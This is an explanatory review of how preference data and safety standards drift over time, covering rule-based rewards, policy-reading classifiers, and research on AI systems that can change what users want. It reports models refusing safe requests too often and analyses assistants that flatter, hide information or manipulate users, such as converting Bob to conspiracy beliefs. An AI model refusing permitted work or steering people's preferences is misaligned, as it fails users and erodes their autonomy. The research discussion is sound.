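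People may be inclined to agree with their earlier words, and a general wish for accurate, polite answers can stay the same while their judgments of particular answers change. But in the follow-up, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues also tested the old ratings directly. They used PRISM's 2023 ratings to tune a version of Llama 3.1, then had the returning participants choose blind among four models' answers. Participants picked the model tuned on everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time and a version that also learned each person's own preferences 31.8%, compared with 22.0% for the original model. Longer answers explain part of this, though the personalized version still led after an adjustment for length. Ratings almost two years old were therefore still useful, but the experiment can't show how much value they had lost because it didn't include a model tuned on new ratings.

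### Selecting what a language model learns

PEARL changes only a selector with about 100,000 parameters, so it can't damage the language models' abilities or improve their answers. If a user now wants short answers and all four models write long ones, the selector has nothing suitable to choose.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, instead update a small set of extra parameters that adapt a language model to one user. Their method scores each new example of the user's writing. The score is higher if the adapted model predicts the example poorly compared with the original model, and lower if the original model gives the text a low probability, which may mean it is garbled. The method trains the adapted model only on the highest-scoring examples. It stores those the model still predicts poorly, and the model can use them when generating text. On research abstracts and product reviews, updating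 selectively gave results 8.0% better than updating on every new example.

SPRInG selects new examples to learn from, while PEARL identifies which learned preferences to treat as less certain. Neither method fully solves the problem of noise. For example, a well-written review that someone dashed off in an unusual mood could score highly in SPRInG, and the model would then learn from it as if the person's taste had changed.

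## Rules and fresh examples: changing the standard without relabelling old data

Keeping, discounting and selectively forgetting old judgments are ways to manage a standard that a model learned in training. A developer can instead keep the standard outside the model and supply it each time the model scores an answer, either as written rules or as a few recent comparisons. When the standard changes, the developer edits the rules or replaces the comparisons without having to relabel the old data.

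### Rules that a language model checks

OpenAI has used written rules in safety training since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain that safety labels are expensive and go out of date when the company changes its guidelines. Labels can also record preferences that nobody intended. For example, some annotators who ranked answers about self-harm favored those with a US hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries.

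The method works as follows:

1. Researchers break the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". Mu and colleagues used 21.
2. For each type of request, rules specify which combinations of propositions are ideal and which are unacceptable. Refusing is ideal when someone asks for malware and unacceptable when someone asks how to steal a base in baseball.
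3. A language model, the grader, reads the answer and estimates the probability φ_i that each proposition is true.
4. The chat model trains on the total reward, R = (reward model's score) + Σ w_i φ_i.

To choose the weights w_i, Mu and colleagues had a language model write one ideal answer, two flawed ones and one unacceptable one for each prompt. They then minimized max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)) over pairs of these answers, so a pair stops affecting the weights once the better answer scores at least one point higher. The minimization takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The rules needed human labels for only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

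Members of the research team then judged the trained chat models without knowing which was which.

| Training data | Avoided unsafe content | Answered safe requests | F1 (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgments only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| The same, plus human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| The same, plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rules did better than human labels because the model trained with them refused fewer safe requests, not because it was safer. Only 70 of the prompts called for a refusal, so the first column is imprecise. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public dataset, an automatic check rated 96.0% of answers safe for the model trained with the rules and 99.8% for the one trained with human labels.

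Mu and colleagues also tried the rules with a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which had made the chat model refuse too often. Adding the rules made the chat model safer and reduced unnecessary refusals by 10%, even though the reward model was still trained on the old data. This is direct evidence that a current rule can override outdated labels.

### Reading the policy at the time of use

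A developer who uses this method still has to retrain the chat model after editing a rule. An edit takes effect sooner in a filter that reads the policy each time it checks an answer. In October 2025, OpenAI released such a filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download. It takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and outputs a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary safety classifiers, which are not given the policy and have to infer it from thousands of labeled examples.

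OpenAI uses an internal version, Safety Reasoner, when it launches new models. The company often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns more about the risks, so it plans some changes of standard from the start.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test that counted an item as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy supplied. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, 46.3% overall would mean about 93% on each policy.

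OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from a written policy. Reasoning about every item is also slow and expensive, and in some launches it took up to 16% of all computing power. The model's written reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given.

### Standards shown by example

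Some standards are easier to show with examples than to write down. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proposes a reward model that reads several of a person's comparisons along with the new pair it must judge. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so adapting it to a new standard requires only new comparisons.

In the simplest version, x lists how two answers differ in each quality, and z is +1 if the person chose the first answer and −1 if they chose the second. The model averages z·x over the example comparisons to get a summary s, then predicts

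P(first answer wins) = sigmoid(sᵀUx_new).

If the person keeps choosing the shorter answer, the summary s has a large entry for brevity. The matrix U, learned from other people's comparisons, converts s into weights, and the model favors the shorter answer in the new pair.

This version has a built-in error. The average vote z is 0.46 when one answer leads by one point and 0.91 when it leads by three, so a preference three times as strong produces a signal only twice as large. U can correct for this among people like those in the training data, but Sun and colleagues prove that for some new raters, the predicted probabilities stay wrong however many comparisons the model is given.

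The paper's conclusion that comparisons alone are not enough to adapt to new kinds of rater is too strong, because its proof covers only a simple one-layer model. Fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to enough varied comparisons does recover a person's weights.

Their solution is to record how long each choice takes, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, half the average vote divided by the average time equals the lead. Sun and colleagues tested this on simulated raters, drawing the raters' weights from two groups for training and a third for the test. They also tested it on 42 people's real choices between pairs of foods, treating a few participants as the new kind of rater. The table shows accuracy for GPT-2, a small language model.

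| Test | Familiar raters, votes only | New raters, votes only | Familiar raters, votes and times | New raters, votes and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 92.5% | 69.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food, 16 comparisons shown | 67.5% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

Response times clearly helped with new raters, but Sun and colleagues didn't test a fixed reward model, so these results don't show how much better adaptation works than one. Response times would also be harder to interpret for AI answers, because they depend heavily on how long the answers take to read.

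*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) does make that comparison, on AI answers and without response times. On a standard benchmark, its model ranked 60.5% of pairs correctly after seeing one example comparison, 67.6% after eight and 70.8% after 64. A fixed reward model scored 70.2%. So when the standard hasn't changed, fresh examples offer almost no advantage over ordinary training, and using only a few gives worse results.

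When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels on the examples, their model followed the new standard on up to 89% of new pairs. A fixed model can't do this, because its rankings stay the same when the standard changes.

### Loosening a rule on medical advice

Suppose an assistant has always told people who ask about medicines to see a doctor. The developer now wants it to give ordinary dosing information and recommend a doctor when there are warning signs. The old dataset contains 1,200 comparisons on the subject, in which annotators usually preferred the more cautious answer.

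| | Stored labels | Written rules | Fresh examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human work | Rejudge the 1,200 comparisons | Edit the rule and label some answers to check the grader | Judge perhaps 16 to 64 pairs by the new standard |
| Reward model | Retrain | Keep, but refit the rule weights | Keep, but show it the new pairs |
| Chat model | Retrain | Retrain | Retrain |

The developer can't just reverse all 1,200 labels, because some of them depended on accuracy or clarity, which people still want. A filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard would apply the new policy starting with the next answer, but this would only stop the filter from blocking dosing information. A chat model trained to send people to the doctor would still do so.

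With written rules, the old judgments can still be useful. Suppose someone asks how much ibuprofen to take, and the developer gives a weight of 2 to "answers the question" and −1 to "refuses". The grader gives responses A and C a 0.95 probability of answering and a 0 probability of refusing. It gives response B a 0 probability of answering and a 0.9 probability of refusing.

| Answer | Old reward model | Rules | Total | Total with doubled rule weights |
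|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives the usual dose | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| B: only refers the user to a doctor | 2.5 | −0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| C: gives a wrong dose | −1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

The rules move A ahead of B, as the developer wants. They add the same amount to A and C, so the ranking of a right dose over a wrong one still comes from the old judgments. This suits partial drift, but the rule weights have to be moderate. If the developer doubles them, the wrong dose scores higher than the referral to a doctor, even though the preference between those two never changed.

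### Graders that keep to the old rule

Editing a rule works only if the grader follows the change. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took content that broke a policy and deleted only the rule it broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard changed its verdict in only 36%, although *AdaGuard* (2026) lists it among models that read policies at the time of use. Li, Zhao and Xiao attribute the failures to the models' prior assumptions about which content is unsafe.

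In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criteria for grading medical answers. A seven-billion-parameter grader changed its verdict on only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but probably not most.

Newer models seem more responsive. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), loosening a policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the intended direction. Moving a policy's exceptions elsewhere, without changing its meaning, still changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. Developers should therefore test an edited rule before relying on it, using some answers whose verdicts ought to change and some whose verdicts ought to stay the same.

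A grader's training can make it go out of date, just as a reward model's can. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard, which Meta had tuned to its own list of harms, on posts from the social network Bluesky. Its F1 score, which here combines the share of flagged posts that were harmful with the share of harmful posts it flagged, was 0.14. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised the score to 0.24, but the general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44 with the same policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) finds that image filters also often recognize risky content but don't reliably follow a changed policy. It improves on this by training with paired cases near a rule's boundary.

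### What rules and examples leave out

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that rules are hard to write for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay. Even for safety, their largest grader was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language but only 82.9% of the time about whether an answer was complete and accurate. In the ibuprofen example, a rule requiring the right dose would help only if the grader knew what it was.

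Rules can also leave trade-offs open. If one answer is clearer and another more thorough, a rule that requires both doesn't determine which is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) shows that a grader may then apply its own weighting without disclosing it. If that weighting comes from the grader's training, the developer has reintroduced an old standard.

Examples can convey a trade-off without anyone stating it, but a small sample may misrepresent what most users prefer. If 70% of users now prefer dosing information to a referral, the majority of five randomly chosen users will prefer the referral 16% of the time. That chance falls to 5% with 15 users and about 2% with 25. Hong and colleagues saw this kind of variation on ordinary conversation, where the standard deviation of accuracy between runs fell from 12.6 points after one example to 3.0 after 64. More examples won't help with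 a subject that none of them cover.

Majumdar and colleagues compared written policies with examples of past decisions. With Google's Gemini 3.5, the full policy scored 0.60 and the best set of examples 0.59, a negligible difference given that only 27 of the 1,000 posts were harmful. The examples cost 2.7 times as much to process. Typical cases of each violation worked best, while past cases similar to the post under review made the models flag too many posts.

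### Who can change a rule

A written rule doesn't weaken with age. If a developer writes that answers about mixing household cleaners must warn of toxic gas, the rule still applies in full after a year in which nobody asks about cleaners. But an outdated rule also stays in full force, because new votes don't weaken it.

Fresh examples do not protect stable values in this way. Hong and colleagues' model followed the reversed examples well, and those examples favored more harmful or dishonest answers. A few careless or malicious comparisons could therefore overturn a standard that millions of earlier votes supported. A developer could guard against this by putting stable values in rules and using examples only for matters such as length and tone.

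Rules also make changes easier to see. When rumors spread online that ChatGPT could no longer give medical advice, The Decoder checked OpenAI's policy change log for its article *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* and found no recent change on sensitive topics. Nobody can check a reward model's parameters that way. But a change log shows only what the policy is, not whether the grader and chat model follow it.

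Written rules give a few people a great deal of influence, much as Meta's constant guidelines gave the company influence over its annotators. *PReMISE* (2026) warns that a flaw in a reusable set of grading rules can spread through every test and training run that uses it. OpenAI decides what goes into the Model Spec, its published overall rules for model behavior, although its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as a public framework that people can help shape. Users who want franker medical answers can gradually change a reward model through their votes, but they would have to persuade OpenAI to change a rule.

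## Which period's preferences a model should serve

Whether a developer updates a model through votes or written rules, someone has to decide whose standard it should follow. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both requests are sincere. The assistant may have helped change her mind by soothing her worries about her health, because doing so kept her satisfied.

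### A model of changing wants

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the action affects what state the world is in next, and one fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state" θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world:

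(state, θ) at time t, plus an action → (state, θ) at time t + 1.

A step can now get a different score from each R_θ, so the designer has to choose which one counts. Four of the choices are:

- **Initial preferences:** the person as they were at the start scores every step.
- **Current preferences:** the person as they are at each step scores that step.
- **Final preferences:** the person as they are at the end scores every step.
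- **Privileged preferences:** the designer picks one θ as correct and uses it throughout.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them makes him a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. Bob the believer scores doing nothing at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100. The table shows the total scores over three steps, starting with the original Bob.

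| Preferences that count | Never show them | Always show them | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | −300 | Never |
| Current | 30 | 100 | Always |
| Final | 30 | 300 | Always |
| Privileged: the original Bob | 30 | −300 | Never |
| Privileged: Bob the believer | −300 | 300 | Always |

With current preferences, converting Bob scores −100 at the first step and +100 at every later one, so it is worthwhile if the system plans at least three steps ahead. With final preferences, it is worthwhile even over a single step, because the converted Bob is the one judging the conversion.

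Serving initial preferences seems safe here only because Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started as a believer, the system would work to keep him one. Serving initial preferences can also push someone into a life they will hate. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to write poetry, even after he has come to dislike it.

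### Influence or inaction

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious. For example, a system that plans only one step ahead isn't rewarded for converting a user to new preferences, but it is still rewarded for clickbait, which gets an immediate click and reduces the user's trust later.

The most cautious objective, ParetoUD, accepts a plan only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This rules out converting Bob, and also much teaching and therapy, where the person may not want the change until it has happened.

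Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but the two examples have exactly the same numbers, so no objective that uses only the numbers can recommend one without the other.

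A compromise between a person's different selves has the same limitation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a rational choice should give some weight to a person's past, present and expected future values. Suppose that the original Bob gets weight p and the believer gets 1 − p. Never showing conspiracy theories is better when

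10p − 100(1 − p) > −100p + 100(1 − p),

which requires p to be above 0.65. With equal weights, the system would convert him, because the believer's scores are more extreme. If the believer's scores were half as large, equal weights would narrowly favor leaving Bob alone. The answer depends on whether 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers dispute whether such comparisons make sense.

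### The case for recent labels and the case for old ones

A developer makes a similar choice when deciding which labels to train on. Giving older comparisons less weight favors the latest judges, while freezing the dataset favors the earliest ones.

The best argument for recent labels is that people's needs change and they correct their mistakes. Someone who has learned to program may no longer want every line of code explained. A labeler who once rewarded a fluent medical answer may have since discovered that such answers can be wrong. A model trained on their old labels would not reflect what they have since learned. Keswani and colleagues, who found unstable choices in their kidney study, argue that an AI that misses such legitimate changes will lose its user's trust. In the simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, tying an AI more closely to historical preferences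 made the population worse off, although faster updating might offset the harm.

The case for using old labels is also strong, because models may have shaped the new ones. Suppose an assistant answers every question confidently for a year, and its users come to see any admission of doubt as a fault. They would then vote against answers that honestly express uncertainty, and retraining on those votes would make the assistant even more confident. Labels from before that year may be the only record of what users wanted without the assistant's influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF already gives a model some incentive to flatter people or hide information from them, since people judge an answer after reading it.

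Collecting fresh labels doesn't reliably undo this kind of influence, because once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he will sincerely say that he wants more of them. But freezing the old labels would also keep the model from adapting to the programmer's change, which nobody would call manipulation.

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones. This is difficult because a change caused by AI can be legitimate, as when a good tutor gives a student a taste for harder problems.

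A developer could estimate how much a new version of its assistant changed people's judgments by adapting the experiment that Chen and colleagues suggest in their Arena study. The developer would keep some willing users on the older version and compare their judgments with those of users who moved to the new one. Whether the change was legitimate would still be a matter of judgment.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting the amount of influence instead. If D_t is the shift in a person's preferences at step t, the system must keep each D_t below a maximum δ and their sum below a budget B. This would prevent sudden, large changes in preferences. The limits could vary by setting, and in education the comparison would be a human tutor's influence. But limiting only the size of the shifts would still treat Bob and Diana alike.

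### Evidence of a feedback loop

The argument for old labels is stronger if models change what their users think. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) investigates a loop in which a model learns its users' beliefs and repeats them, and the users take the repetition as independent confirmation. The model then learns their increased confidence and passes that on too.

In their mathematical version, people estimate an unknown number from their own noisy measurements and from what a shared model tells them. The group ends up confident in a wrong answer if

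(number of people) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

where λ₁ is the weight the model gives to each person's stated belief and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the model's. With 100 people, the loop takes over once both weights exceed 0.1.

Qiu, He and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, but whether it is weak depends on how λ₁ changes with the number of people. If the model averages its users' beliefs, giving each of 100 people a weight of 0.01, then λ₂ has to exceed 1, which means people would have to trust the model more than themselves. The result also concerns a question with a correct answer, whereas a preference for short replies has no true value to drift away from. A similar loop could still make people more attached to that preference.

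They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, an "authority", played by the same model, summarized everyone's opinions, and the simulated people updated theirs after reading the summary. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows the loop can work in principle, but the setup made convergence likely because the instructions specified how much the simulated people should trust the authority, and no new evidence came from outside.

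The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations on a website that offered free access to ChatGPT. Qiu, He and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of GPT. But over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, the estimated effect of a new version was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

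A new version may attract different uses, and Qiu, He and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops happened. The measure also depends on the range of subjects people bring up, which can narrow without anyone changing their opinion. WildChat is therefore weak evidence that models have changed how people judge answers. A developer has reason to check for this effect, but not to assume it has contaminated recent labels.

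### Following and predicting nine centuries of values

If the latest judgments might be wrong, a developer could try to predict where values are heading. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built a test of this from 38 GB of historical text dating from 1221 to 2022. They further trained the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 separately on each century's texts, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past. They describe each model's values with 19 numbers, based on its answers to a questionnaire about moral dilemmas and worldviews.

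An AI system then learns from the preferences of each century's stand-in, in chronological order. The "follow" task scores the system on how closely its values resemble those of the current century, while the "predict" task gives more weight to resemblance to later centuries.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues compared retraining on the latest century's labels with training on labels extrapolated from several centuries. If people preferred answer B in one century (−1) and answer A in the next (+1), a straight line through the two labels gives +3 for the following century. If people preferred A both times, the label stays at +1, so a preference that has just changed counts three times as much as one that stayed the same. The table shows the best score for each approach.

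| Training method | Follow: latest labels | Follow: extrapolation | Predict: latest labels | Predict: extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 4.3 | 6.8 | 23.3 | 29.5 |
| DPO | 7.0 | 6.9 | 31.7 | 31.3 |

With DPO, following the latest labels did slightly better than extrapolation on both tasks, including the one that rewards foresight. With RLHF, extrapolation did much better, but it also did better at following current preferences, where foresight shouldn't help. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to more stable training. In a third task, where the AI's answers also influence the simulated people, extrapolation scored 39.0 with DPO, while following the latest labels scored 36.7 with DPO and 38.6 with RLHF.

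The paper describes these results as exploratory and acknowledges that its models reflect historical values only weakly. One likely reason is that Llama 3 had already learned from modern text. The documents are also almost entirely in English, and steps of a century are far too long to help a developer who retrains every few months.

Even with better data, the predict task would not settle which period's preferences a model should serve. It counts resemblance to later centuries as progress, which assumes that later people have more authority. That seems right for the abolition of slavery, but a society can also become crueler, and a system that extrapolated that trend would adopt crueler values before the society did.

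### Which attitudes moved

Surveys that repeat a question show how much attitudes change. Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, compared answers to 408 questions in 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. For each question and country, they took an early survey and a recent one. For each point on the answer scale, they compared the share of people in each survey who chose that answer or a lower one, then averaged the differences. A result of 0 means no change, and 1 means the largest possible change.

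| Size of change | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 or less ("stable") | 2,607 | 25% |
| 0.03 to 0.10 | 5,535 | 53% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 1,828 | 18% |
| 0.20 or more | 390 | 4% |

Most attitudes changed only a little. One of the few large changes was in France, where the share of people who agreed that there was too much worry about the environment and too little about prices and jobs fell from 46.5% in 2010 to 17.4% in 2020. Canadian attitudes to abortion also changed markedly between 1999 and 2022. By contrast, Americans' views of how much conflict there was between the unemployed and people with jobs changed by only 0.024 between 1987 and 1992.

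The most common answer often stays the same when attitudes change. In Bangladesh, the share of respondents who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, a change of 0.25 on the scale, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. The most common answer also stayed the same in 68.2% of the comparisons in which attitudes shifted. A preference dataset that keeps only the majority verdict on each pair could hide drift in the same way.

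Whether a country looks stable also depends on the dates compared. The American comparison covers only five years, and comparing two surveys misses any change that reversed between them. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, traced 40 countries through at least three surveys each. They found that four barely moved, ten moved in a fairly constant direction and seven seemed to reverse direction. The pattern in the other nineteen was unclear.

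Surveys are a more reliable guide to which values have changed than a language model's estimates. Saha and colleagues asked six models to estimate the survey answers for both years, and tested each model on the three-quarters of questions on which it was strongest. For the largest shifts, the models gave identical estimates for the two years in 10–33% of cases. When their estimates differed, they usually had the direction right but typically captured 26–40% of the change. They also predicted a noticeable change in about a third of the stable cases.

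The models had particular trouble with changes in political attitudes. On questions about democracy, they were close for both years in 71% of stable cases but only 17% of cases with large shifts. Daryani and colleagues found that four other models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had similar problems and rarely reproduced a country's change of direction. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason not to let a language model decide which old labels to discard.

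### Whether data can identify a stable value

A developer who wants to protect stable values needs a way to recognize them. Three plausible signs are that a preference lasts, that people endorse it when they think it over, and that different groups share it. The invented examples below show how these signs can conflict.

| Preference | Lasts | Endorsed on reflection | Shared across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
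| Praise for one's own writing, deserved or not | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recipes that respect a religious diet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frequent reminders that the assistant is an AI | No | Yes, at the time | Yes, at the time |

If a developer protected every lasting preference, that would include the preference for flattery, and the model would keep flattering people. Protecting only the preferences that all groups share would exclude the religious diet, although the people who follow it may care about it more than anything else in the table.

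Each sign can also mislead by itself. A preference may seem to last because nobody has collected new labels on the subject, as with the warning about household cleaners. Bob the believer would endorse his new outlook no matter how long he reflected on it. And groups may agree because they have all been using the same assistant.

More data of the same kind would not solve this. Bob's and Diana's records are identical, so no definition of a stable value that uses only those records can distinguish the two. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases. A developer could record what people knew when they judged an answer, which assistant they had been using and why they changed their minds. That would help distinguish a corrected mistake from a habit picked up from the assistant, but someone would still have to decide which reasons for changing should count.

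One natural rule is to respect changes that people direct themselves. This works for the programmer who chose to learn, and it gives a reason to distrust Bob's conversion. It doesn't settle Alice's case, because she freely made a promise to bind her later self and may have just as freely chosen to break it. Asking her which request should count may not help, since her answer could depend on whether she is hungry.
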